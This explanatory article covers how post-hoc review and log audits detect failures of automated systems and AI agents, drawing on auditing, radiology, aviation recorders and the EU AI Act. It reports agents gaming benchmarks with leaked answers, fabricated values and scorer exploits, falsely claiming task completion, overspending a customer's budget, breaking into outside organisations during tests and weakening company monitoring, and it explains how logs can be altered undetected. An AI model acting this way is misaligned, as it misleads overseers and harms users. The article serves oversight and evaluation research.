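# Can human review after the fact detect failures of automated systems? Methods and limits of auditing

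## What is post-hoc review, and what has to go right for it to find a failure?

Post-hoc review is the examination of records of what an automated system has already done. For example, a bank employee might go back over a month of loan decisions made by a program, or an engineer might read in the morning what an AI agent (a language model that plans and acts through software tools) did overnight. An audit is a post-hoc review that follows a stated method and ends in a stated conclusion. The reviewer examines a log, which stores the system's inputs, outputs and actions. A transcript is the log of a single run of an AI model or agent, with its messages, tool calls and tool results.

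Much of what we know about how well reviewers perform comes from fields older than AI, such as company auditing, radiology and hospital chart review. Reviewers in these fields mostly re-examine work done by people, but they have the same task of finding failures in the record after it is too late to prevent them.

Testing before release, unlike post-hoc review, happens before anyone depends on the system and uses inputs that the testers chose, so it covers the situations they thought of. Live monitoring happens while the system runs and can stop an action. For AI agents, the central requirement in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) is that a monitor examine an action before the action has an effect outside the system. One measure of the monitor's worth is the share of unsafe actions it intercepts in time. Post-hoc review can't intercept actions, but its reviewers can see the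 whole run, take weeks over it, and sometimes already know how things turned out. Monitoring and post-hoc review may use the same tools. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scanner, an automated search of logs by fixed rule or by language model, can run during execution or afterwards.

In practice, people rely heavily on reviewing output afterwards. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits beforehand, drafted plans with the agent, reviewed its output afterwards and, rarely, watched it work. They talked most about the review. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so the habit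 may not carry over to runs that last for hours.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that better testing can't replace reading the logs of agents on benchmarks, the standard task sets on which developers compare them. Its reason is that agents solve complex tasks in ways that surprise the people who set them, and these surprises can't be specified in advance. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), for example, reports that an agent in the official code of the TAU-bench benchmark had actual benchmark problems among the worked examples in its prompt, so it had seen some of the answers. The researchers discovered the leak through log analysis, after they had finished evaluating the agent.

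### Recorded, selected, recognised

For a review to find a failure, the log must hold a trace of it, someone must select that record for reading, and the reviewer must recognise what the record shows. If any of these does not happen, the review misses the failure. The chance of finding it is therefore a product:

P(found) = P(recorded) × P(selected, if recorded) × P(recognised, if selected)

Suppose that 90% of failures leave a trace in the log, that a reviewer reads one record in ten at random, and that the reviewer recognises a failure half the time when reading its record. Out of 1,000 failures, 900 leave a trace, the reviewer sees 90 of those, and the reviewer recognises 45. The review therefore finds 4.5% of the failures.

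Perfect logging would raise that result only to 5%. If reviewers instead recognised every failure they looked at, it would double to 9%. Reading every record would raise it to 45%, but no higher, because reviewers would still miss failures that left no trace and fail to recognise some of those that did.

Company auditors have worked with these distinctions for decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, gives an example of the recording problem in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. An auditor cannot discover omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find sales the company never booked, the auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping documents.

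Selection depends on the sampling frame, the set of records from which the auditor draws a sample. If a company runs 10,000 agent tasks and its search tool covers 9,000 of them, the frame is 9,000, and a failure among the other 1,000 can't be selected however large the sample. Under the PCAOB rules, every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected, but an auditor can easily break that rule without noticing. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its transcripts in July 2026 for real systems that its models had broken into during tests, it left out a set of transcripts that held a fourth incident. Selection can also fail because of a software setting. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an internal option that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking conversations also stopped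 them from logging what they flagged. The raw transcripts still existed, but nothing directed a reviewer to the ones that mattered.

An auditor can also find more failures than a random sample would by choosing which records to review. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit a limit or had tool errors, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps. A tenth of the records, chosen this way, may contain far more than a tenth of the failures. This helps only with failures that look odd from the outside, and a failure that resembles ordinary work may be less likely to be selected than in a random sample.

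Sampling statistics don't account for a reviewer's failure to recognise an error. The PCAOB rules class this as "nonsampling risk", which covers everything that can go wrong apart from the draw of the sample, including an auditor examining every document and missing the misstatements in them. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who will tolerate an error rate of up to 5%, and who finds no errors in a sample of 60, may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. If 5% of items were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Applying that figure to the auditor's findings assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who recognises only half of them would find none with probability 0.975^60, or about 22%. The same sample then supports a much weaker conclusion, and nothing in the sample reveals this. In the appendix,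 where the PCAOB multiplies together the risks that successive checks all fail, a footnote assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible because of audit firms' quality controls. Making the same assumption about a reviewer of AI transcripts would need separate justification.

### Slips and lack of understanding

A reviewer can read the record of a failure and still miss it, either because their attention slips or because they do not know the system well enough to recognise the failure. Suppose that in the middle of a long transcript, an agent issues a command that switches off a backup. A reviewer who knows the command may skim past it because they are tired or preoccupied with an earlier problem. Another reviewer, who does not know what the command does, reads the line with full attention and finds nothing wrong with it. Reading more slowly would not help this second reviewer.

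Radiologists have counted something close to this split, because their images stay on file and colleagues can look again. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Brady (2016) reports that 60–80% of errors are perceptual, meaning the radiologist does not notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. The other 20–40% are cognitive, meaning the radiologist notices the abnormality but misjudges what it means. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* repeats these figures and calls the two kinds a "miss" and a "misunderstanding". Brady also cites a set of 1,269 errors from a US Army hospital, of which 42% were abnormalities the radiologist did not report, 22% arose because the radiologist stopped looking after finding a first abnormality, and 9% came from faulty reasoning.

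So when trained people read a familiar kind of image, most errors are slips. Brady describes another experiment that supports this. Three experienced radiologists re-read 60 scans without knowing the earlier reports, and they disagreed in a major way with their own previous readings in 32% of cases and with colleagues' readings in 26%. Their training had not changed between the readings, so much of their disagreement with themselves must come from something less stable than knowledge. However, the error counts are biased because they include only errors that somebody later recognises. They would miss any error involving a sign that no radiologist yet knows how to read.

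The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues often reviewed code in languages or libraries they didn't know well. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and it all "looked legit". Another said that when the agent used an unfamiliar library, they usually had to trust the model. The first two links held here, because every record was available and the reviewer read it. But it is unclear how much this reading helped to detect failures.

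The difference matters because both situations can produce the same average. The recognition rate of 0.5 in the example above might mean that a reviewer catches any given failure half the time. A second reviewer whose misses are independent of the first's would then raise the recognition rate to 0.75, and the success rate of the whole review from 4.5% to 6.75%. But the same 0.5 could also mean that reviewers always catch half of the failure types and never catch the rest, because nobody on the team understands the part of the system where those occur. In that case, adding reviewers from the same team doesn't help. How well human review can detect failures of automated systems depends largely on which of these situations the reviewers are in.

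Telling slips from misunderstandings afterwards is harder than it looks, because a failure seems obvious once somebody has pointed it out. Brady cites a study of earlier mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know the outcome identified signs of cancer in 41% of the earlier images, while those who knew it identified them in 75%. Anyone who classifies old misses already knows the outcome, and will be tempted to count too many as slips.

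### How misses come to light

When reviewers miss a failure, they enter "no failure found" in the audit file, just as they do for a record with nothing wrong in it. Identifying the missed failures therefore requires information that the review did not produce.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) faced this limit in a personal-assistant system built on language models. It documents 22 incidents in which the system failed for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. The collection includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed, and Wu acknowledges that those still undetected are missing. The study covers a single system, which its only operator studied with an AI model as co-worker. No independent person checked the classification, though more checkers would not have supplied the missing failures.

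There are three ways to learn what reviewers missed. One is to plant known failures among the records and count how many the reviewers find. Wu did the equivalent for automatic checks by breaking the system on purpose to see whether each check fired. The need for this became clear when 67 checks were found to have been running on empty text for months. The result of planting applies only to the kinds of failure that the planter thought of.

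The second way is to review the same cases with a different method. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own reporting systems had captured harm events that inspectors had identified in an earlier study. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), there were 299 harm events among 770 patients, and hospitals answered survey questions about 266 of the events; 49% had not been captured, and a further 16% were unclear. HHS OIG found that in many cases hospital staff had seen the event but did not consider it harm, often because the hospital used a narrow definition. A comparison like this cannot reveal events that both methods missed.

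Finally, the harm may surface elsewhere, as when a patient falls ill or dies and has an autopsy. In a study of 100 intensive care deaths that Brady cites, 16% of the autopsies revealed a major diagnosis that doctors had missed and that might have changed the treatment. This route is less dependable for automated systems. Anthropic's July search showed that its models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic could at first reach only two of them, and neither had noticed. In Wu's system, people found about 70% of the silent failures by noticing that the output looked strange, but this method misses failures whose output looks normal.

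### Measuring a review

Sensitivity is the share of real failures among the examined records that a review finds. If a reviewer reads 200 transcripts that contain 40 failures and finds 30 of them, sensitivity is 30/40, or 75%. Sensitivity measures only the recognition link, which is why the review that found 4.5% of all failures could have a sensitivity of 50%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are real failures. If the same reviewer flagged 50 transcripts to find those 30, precision is 30/50, or 60%.

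Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because it only requires re-checking what the review flagged. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* validated its automated log analysis this way, by reading a sample of the flagged logs. This check can estimate how many alarms were false, but not how many failures raised no alarm. To estimate the missed failures, somebody must also sample the records that the scanner did not flag, as Dubois and colleagues advise. That estimate still depends on how well the people reading the sample recognize failures.

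Where no answer key exists, auditors often fall back on agreement between reviewers. Kappa measures this agreement with a correction for chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 records and give the same verdict on 90. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much weaker agreement than 90% suggests. Calculating kappa requires records that two people have judged separately. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a review of agents that carry out tasks on websites, the agreement figures cover only the runs that two reviewers annotated independently.

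Agreement also varies with the failure type. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), annotators who judged agents on research tasks found it easier to settle cases with a concrete trace, such as a code file that contradicts the agent's report, than cases that depended on how the agent had reasoned. Kappa doesn't measure whether reviewers are correct, so two reviewers with the same gap in their knowledge can flag the same records, miss the same failures and score a kappa of 1.

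## What must the record contain for a reviewer to have a chance?

Reviewers can also agree on a wrong verdict because they have all read the same incomplete log. Whether a failure leaves a trace depends mostly on what engineers decide before the system runs: which events the software logs, how long the company keeps the records, and who can change them.

### What a usable log holds

A usable log of an AI agent contains the inputs (the task, the standing instructions and any documents the agent read) and the outputs. It also contains each tool call, which is a command the agent sends to other software, and its result. It records the files, databases and accounts that bear on the task as they were before and after the run. Version numbers identify the model, instructions and tools used in the run. Timestamps put the events in order, and links between runs let a reviewer follow a task across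 several runs. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, also recommends identifiers for the training data and the process that generated the model, so that a reviewer can trace unwanted behaviour to causes that predate the run.

Suppose an online shop has charged some customers £20 twice and asks an agent to refund them. At 9:00 the agent queries the payments database, which returns 100 customers and a notice that 12 more rows exist. The agent ignores the notice and submits 100 refunds. The payment service accepts 97 and rejects three. At 9:06 the agent reports that every affected customer has received a refund.

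Three other things went wrong. A colleague had already refunded five of the 97 customers by hand earlier that morning. The agent's instructions, then in version 7, required a manager's approval for any batch above £1,000, but nobody approved this £1,940 batch. A scheduling program also wrongly classified the slow run as crashed and started a second run, which refunded the same customers again.

| Left out of the log | What the reviewer reads | Failure that disappears |
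|---|---|---|
| Tool results | A sensible query, 100 refund commands and a report of success | 15 customers received nothing |
| Environment state | 97 accepted refunds | Five customers already had their money back |
| Versions | A batch that complies with today's instructions, version 8, which set the limit at £5,000 | The agent needed approval under version 7 |
| Links between runs | Two runs that each look normal | The shop paid the same refunds twice |

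If a log contained only the request, the commands and the final report, no number of reviewers could find any of the four failures from it. So an average such as "90% of failures leave a trace" can obscure types of failure that never leave one.

Environment state is the hardest of these to record. Few companies could afford to copy a whole database for every run, so engineers have to choose what to save. If they saved only the rows that the agent read, reviewers still couldn't find the five double payments from the log, because the agent never looked at the list of earlier refunds. The engineers would have had to realise beforehand that this list mattered. Version numbers are easier to record, but they help only if the shop has also kept a copy of version 7.

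*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a good technical log is not enough where people and AI systems share the work. Current logs typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. According to the paper, many serious failures come from breakdowns between the people and the system, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercised in practice. If a manager had approved the £1,940 batch, an ordinary log might show her name and the time, but a reviewer would also need to know whether she had seen the notice about the 12 missing rows.

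### Missing and altered entries

A log can lack whole runs as well as details. If the software writes its entry only when a run ends, a run that crashes leaves nothing, and crashed runs are a likely place to find failures. Engineers can avoid this by having the software write one entry before each action and another after it, so that a crash leaves the first without the second. Numbering the entries exposes gaps, since entry 43 shouldn't follow entry 41, but it can't reveal a run that never reached the logging software. To detect those runs, an auditor needs a count from another source, such as the model supplier's invoice. If the invoice covers 10,000 runs and the log holds 9,400, 600 are missing.

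The log must also still exist when somebody has a reason to read it. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, the longest silent failure lasted 60 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of how such a failure began, and probably of the change that caused it. Keeping everything forever can conflict with privacy law, which may require the company to delete the personal data that transcripts often contain.

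Append-only storage, one of two common ways companies protect a log against alteration, accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones. It works only if neither the agent under review nor anyone else who might want to alter the log has the administrator rights to lift that restriction.

A hash chain doesn't prevent alteration but makes it detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can in practice find a second text that matches it. The software computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

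h(n) = H(h(n−1) joined to entry n)

Suppose a log has 100 entries, and someone changes entry 40 from "three refunds rejected" to "no refunds rejected". Entry 40 no longer matches its fingerprint. The culprit can compute a new one, but each later fingerprint depends on the one before it, so all the fingerprints from 41 to 100 must change too. If an auditor saved the original final fingerprint, h(100), somewhere the culprit can't reach, it will differ from the new one and the auditor will know that someone has altered the log.

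Without that outside copy, a person who controls the whole log can quickly recompute all 61 fingerprints and leave a consistent chain. They can also delete the last ten entries and leave a valid chain of 90. The more often the company sends a fingerprint to an outside party, the fewer entries someone can change undetected. With hourly copies, only entries from the past hour are at risk. A hash chain also can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. If the software originally wrote "no refunds rejected" when it had rejected some, the chain will show only that nobody has changed the entry since.

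### Flight recorders

Aviation regulators decide in advance what the record must contain. US rules list 88 quantities that the flight data recorder must capture on airliners built since August 2002. They include time, altitude, airspeed, and the positions of the pilots' controls and of the surfaces those controls move. The rules also set how accurately and how often the recorder must sample each quantity, and require it to keep the last 25 hours of operation.

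Investigators therefore know in advance what a recorder should contain, and can compare accidents across airlines. Because the list covers both the pilot's controls and the surfaces they move, investigators can also distinguish what the pilot commanded from what the aircraft did. Recorders did not always capture both. Boeing 737s crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991 and near Pittsburgh in 1994, and neither aircraft's recorder captured the position of the rudder. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) closed the first investigation in 1992 without finding a cause. It spent more than four years on the second before concluding that the rudder had probably moved the opposite way to the pilot's command, and in 2001 it revised its finding on the first crash to match. The US aviation regulator lengthened the list of required quantities in 1997, while the second investigation was still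 under way.

So even the fixed list includes items added after accidents that investigators could not explain using an earlier list. AI agents have a much shorter history, and their environments vary more than aircraft do. A regulator could require every agent to record tool results and version numbers, but would struggle to write a general rule that identified the shop's list of earlier refunds as something to record.

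Specifying what a record must contain also doesn't help if the recording is lost before review. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it in time after landing, so the NTSB had no cockpit audio of the event.

### Records that the system writes about itself

Much of an agent's transcript is text that the agent wrote, whereas a flight recorder takes most of its data from sensors. In the refund example, the final message is good evidence of what the agent reported, but it is not evidence that the customers got their money. The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers, can also mislead reviewers, even AI ones. Other kinds of software can produce misleading records too. The UK Post Office relied on accounts produced by its own faulty Horizon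 software to prosecute people who ran its branches.

A reviewer is better off with records from software that the agent doesn't control. The shop could route all tool calls through a separate program that logs them, and compare that log with the payment service's list of transactions. The shop's bank statement would be an independent reference, meaning evidence of the correct outcome from a source other than the audited system. The reviewer has to check where each record comes from, because a dashboard that draws its figures from the agent's log will always agree with that log.

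Separation also matters because an agent with enough access can change the monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's internal monitoring, as Ghaffary reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026).

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes logging duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III), and safety components of products that other EU laws regulate (Annex I). The provider develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer uses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several of the duties.

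| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers build systems that can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs under their control | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployers monitor the system in use and keep its logs | Same dates |
| 72 | Providers monitor the system after sale | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Providers report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

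The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires logs of events "relevant for" identifying risks, monitoring the system after sale and monitoring its operation, but leaves providers to work out which events those are. It doesn't mention tool results or environment state, and it doesn't prohibit altering the logs. It sets minimum contents, as the flight recorder list does, only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A reviewer could use them to re-examine a false match. But if the system failed to recognise someone, the provider needn't have logged the image, so the reviewer might have nothing to check.

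*Article 19* of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes from the company Bauer Group, gives the same minimum for deployers. Six months of logs would have covered every failure in Wu's collection, but would not cover, for example, a biased recruitment system that somebody challenges a year later.

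Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. The Omnibus dropped a plan for a binding template and gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit falls to two days for some types of incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), says the first report may be incomplete and the provider must then investigate.

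*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of the duty to report serious incidents. But the deadline starts when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so the duty spreads knowledge of failures that people have already noticed and does little to uncover those nobody has noticed.

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act apply from the general date in August 2026, because the exceptions in *Article 113* don't cover them. But the rules that define a high-risk system start only in December 2027, so the reporting duty may have little practical effect before then. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore use an older system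 for years without any duty under the Act to log what the system does.

The Act does not specify who must read the logs. None of the five articles sets how many logs a person must examine, by what method, or how many failures the examination should be able to find. Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no test of whether they can recognise a failure in a log. The Omnibus also softened the general duty on staff knowledge. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but the amended text explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level of it.

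Outside experts may sometimes read the logs. The Omnibus allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to order companies to retain data, to demand access to their systems and explanations of them, and to appoint independent auditors, though it doesn't require the Office to appoint any. These powers mainly cover systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

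## How is an audit of AI agents' logs carried out, and what has it found?

The EU AI Act doesn't specify how to read an agent's logs, but researchers who test agents on benchmarks have developed a method, which Dubois and colleagues describe in seven steps. Most of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Others work at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or at universities and research groups. They acknowledge that much of what they know comes from informal experiments and anecdotes, so the steps are closer to practical advice than to a tested procedure.

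Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 200 questions to answer by searching the web, with ten attempts at each. An automatic scorer passes 800 of the 2,000 runs. Benchmark answers sometimes end up online, so the evaluator asks whether the agent cheated.

### Stating the question and fixing the frame

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends first deciding whether the audit is meant to find out if an agent ever cheats or to measure how much cheating inflated its score, because the aim determines how much proof the audit needs. One confirmed case is enough to show that the agent sometimes cheats. When looking for one, the evaluator should worry mainly about missing a rare real case and can tolerate false alarms, since a person can check each one. To measure how much cheating inflated the score, the evaluator needs the rate of cheating, which both false alarms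 and misses would distort.

The sampling frame also depends on the question. Only passes can inflate a score, so an evaluator checking for inflation can sample from the 800 passes alone. To find out whether the agent ever cheats, the evaluator needs all 2,000 runs, including those that crashed, because an agent may look for leaked answers and still fail. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues filter out incomplete runs, which makes the data tidier but would also discard a run that crashed because the agent had tampered with the scorer.

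To tell whether an agent copied a benchmark's answer, a reviewer needs the answers, which logs don't usually contain. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding background information such as published solutions when preparing the logs.

### Choosing transcripts to read

Evaluators read transcripts by hand before automating any of the work, though Dubois and colleagues warn that researchers are often tempted to rush this step. They advise reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. When one moment matters, the five turns before and after it may be more useful than the whole run. This reading teaches the evaluator what cheating looks like in these particular logs, and the evaluator notes anything odd along the way.

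The way the evaluator picks the transcripts limits what they can conclude from them.

| Selection | What it tends to turn up | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Typical runs, and few rare failures | A rate for the whole frame |
| By score | Passes on hard tasks by an agent that fails easy ones; narrow passes and narrow failures | An explanation of why the scorer passed or failed such runs |
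| By length | Very short passes that may be shortcuts; long runs stuck in a loop | A comparison of short runs with long ones |
| By suspicion, such as error messages or the benchmark's name in a search | The most failures per hour of reading | Proof that a kind of failure occurs, but not how often |

An evaluator can combine these methods by keeping track of how many runs each group contains. Suppose 50 of the 800 passes took suspiciously few steps. The evaluator reads all 50 and finds 20 cases of cheating, then reads a random 75 of the other 750 and finds three more. Three in 75 is 4%, which suggests about 30 cases among the 750. Adding the first 20 gives about 50 cases, or about 6% of all passes.

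If the evaluator had read only the suspicious runs, they would have confirmed 20 cases and missed the other 30. Applying the 40% rate from those runs to all 800 passes would then have given an estimate of 320 cases. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling rare but important kinds of transcript, and any overall rate estimated from such a sample needs to be corrected for the oversampling.

### Deciding what counts

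An evaluator will soon find runs that are hard to classify as cheating or not. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* gives several real examples. One agent had to find the late-night restaurant closest to a park. It came across its exact question in a dataset on Hugging Face, with the answer "McDonald's", and then planned a search to confirm it. Another agent found its task in a similar dataset and carried on without using it. A third had to reproduce a scientific result by running the original code, but couldn't get the code to run and guessed the result from what it knew of the field.

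Reviewers use a rubric, a written rule for classifying runs, so that they treat such cases alike. The leaderboard's rubric for web research flags a run if its "apparent success hinges on leakage", forbidden tools or manipulation of the scorer. The agent that ignored the dataset therefore didn't cheat. The McDonald's case is harder, because the reviewer has to judge whether the agent would have reached the answer anyway. For customer service tasks, the researchers used a narrower rubric that covered only clear cases, so the cheating rates on the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

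*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes writing a rubric as a gradual narrowing, in which the evaluator starts with a general question, reads examples, and turns the question into a set of conditions. In this example there might be three conditions: the run passed, the agent opened a page containing the benchmark's answers, and it submitted one of those answers without establishing it from another source.

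These conditions are clear, but they cover only one way of cheating. If an agent rewrote the scorer's code, a reviewer who followed them strictly would record no cheating. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category, with an explanation, for unexpected cases, but this works only if the reviewer recognises that something is wrong.

### Building and checking a scanner

Few people could read all 2,000 transcripts. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390, many of them as long as a novel. The evaluator therefore builds a scanner, and the simplest kind looks for particular words. Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find runs in which agents refused to do cybersecurity tasks. The scanner found a few cases, but reading by hand showed that agents also used other words to refuse. A search for "Hugging Face" would likewise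 miss an agent that found the answers on a blog.

The alternative is to give a language model the transcript and the rubric. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces a free tool for this. Its ready-made scanners include ones that look for refusals and for signs that an agent has noticed it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues list precautions, several based on faults they have seen. Scanners sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, so the instructions must tell them to grade. They also report content that isn't there, so the evaluator should make them cite the relevant lines. Scanners often perform poorly on long transcripts, and splitting these into parts helps. But an evaluator who is looking for inconsistencies across a run needs to keep the transcript whole.

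The evaluator then compares the scanner's verdicts with human labels on a sample of runs. The sample should include passes and failures, every category in the rubric, and runs that the scanner did not flag. Ideally, the people labelling it don't know the scanner's verdicts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* adds that the sample should, where possible, exclude runs the evaluator used to refine the rubric. One careful person can label a plain fact, such as whether the agent opened a certain page, but several people should label each run when the rubric requires judgement, as in the McDonald's case.

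Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner scored 0.998 on this test by F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. But only one researcher labelled the runs, and the account of the test is inconsistent. GPT-5 is named as the scanner, but the score is credited to Sonnet 4, and 400 runs are described as a quarter of a set of 1,247, when they are about a third.

When the researchers looked through the output, they found that some agents had given up on tasks by claiming the tasks were unsolvable. They widened their definition of refusal to include this. A scanner can therefore agree almost perfectly with a human even when the definition they share is incomplete.

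### Reporting the rates

The evaluator should first report how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs separately. If the agent opened leaked answers mostly in runs that it failed, cheating can't have raised its score much. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that agents on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, made tool errors in 98% of their failed runs and in all of their successful ones, so the presence of tool errors doesn't explain why runs failed.

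An audit's definitions can exaggerate the link between a problem and failure. On the web research benchmark AssistantBench, the leaderboard reports environmental barriers, such as a crashed browser, in 56% of failed runs and only 2% of successful ones. Much of this difference comes from how the rubric defines a barrier, since it counts one only if the agent gave no final answer, and a run without an answer is very unlikely to succeed.

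Each rate also needs a range. In the web search example, finding three cases among 75 runs gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 11% for the true rate. The total number of cheating runs could therefore be between 26 and 104, or 3% to 13% of the passes.

Even this range is too narrow if an agent tends to behave the same way each time it attempts a task. UK AISI's analysis covered nine models, each with ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, and one agent refused in 10% of its attempts. If all 710 attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. If the agent always behaved the same way on the same task, there would be only 71 independent observations and the margin would be 7 points. The true margin is probably between the two. The evaluator in the example has the same problem, because the agent attempted each question ten times.

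A rate can't establish a cause either. In the leaderboard's runs, agents that recovered from an error were more likely to succeed, but this may be because easier tasks make both recovery and success more likely. To test this, the researchers would have had to save each run at the point of the error, correct the error and let the agent continue, which they could not afford.

### Scores that were too high

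The leaderboard's researchers ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and analysed 2,184 transcripts from four of those benchmarks. They used GPT-5 to read the transcripts through Docent, a tool that searches transcripts for behaviour a user describes. They chose six categories in advance: violations of instructions, tool errors, self-correction, double-checking, environmental barriers and cheating.

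In the web research runs, the audit found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's own answers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* later described agents in such cases as copying the answers. This overstates the printed examples, because in two of the three the agent did not use what it had found. Other shortcuts were clearer. One agent, asked to calculate a grid of physical quantities, returned a grid of zeros. Another couldn't run a script, so it edited in made-up values.

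To check GPT-5's flags, people reviewed flagged runs for three combinations of category and benchmark. They confirmed 87% of 49 runs in the first, all 31 in the second, and 94% of 36 in the third. These checks did not cover the cheating category, so they give no direct evidence of how reliable the cheating flags were. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.82, which measures agreement between GPT-5 and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, not between people.

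The researchers found the leaked answers in the TAU-bench agent's prompt only after spending $1,000 on runs they then had to exclude. The transcripts included 550 from that benchmark, so selecting the right logs for review was probably not the obstacle. A person or a model had to notice that the worked examples matched the test questions. The researchers' rubric for cheating on this benchmark mentions leaked answers, but they refined their rubrics as they went along and do not say which search found the leak. It is therefore unclear whether they found it by checking for a fixed category or by asking a more open question.

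CAISI also built AI tools to find and fix examples of cheating in its tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, which does not give the number of logs or any measure of agreement. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports that CAISI found that agents on cybersecurity tasks had looked up published solutions containing the exact answers, and that some had exploited bugs in the scoring.

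A score can also make an agent look safer than it is. In the TAU-bench runs, which simulate airline customer service, the leaderboard's researchers found an agent that spent $2,010 for a customer with a $1,000 budget and charged the wrong payment method. A benchmark that records only success or failure gives this agent a zero, the same score as an agent that declines to act.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* examines a related weakness in the same benchmark. It covers 13 tasks in which a simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy, with a language model judging how often the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had roughly equal scores.

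### Scores that were too low

The clearest evidence from human readers concerns the opposite error, where a scorer fails an agent that did the job. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, GPT-5.5 attempted 165 website tasks in each of four set-ups, and the automatic scorer failed 468 of the 660 runs. People reviewed those 468 runs and found that 47, or one in ten, had succeeded. After correction, the success rate in the best set-up rose from 31% to 38%.

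The reviewers relied on evidence in a strict order: the state of the website, then screenshots and the results of each action, then the agent's answer, and last the agent's own notes. In one run the agent correctly worked out a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes but gave its final answer in an invalid format. In another it entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran the report. The reviewers kept that run marked as a failure, even though the agent had claimed substantial progress in its notes. Such notes were generally a poor guide. In the best set-up, the agent claimed 100% completion in seven of the 102 runs that had really failed.

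The reviewers didn't examine the 192 runs that the scorer had passed, so their corrections could only raise the success rate. If one in ten of those passes were wrong, the number of successes would fall by 19. The audit also can't show whether the agent cheated to pass any of those runs. The reviewers sent ambiguous cases to a second reviewer, but the paper doesn't report how many reviewers there were or how often they agreed.

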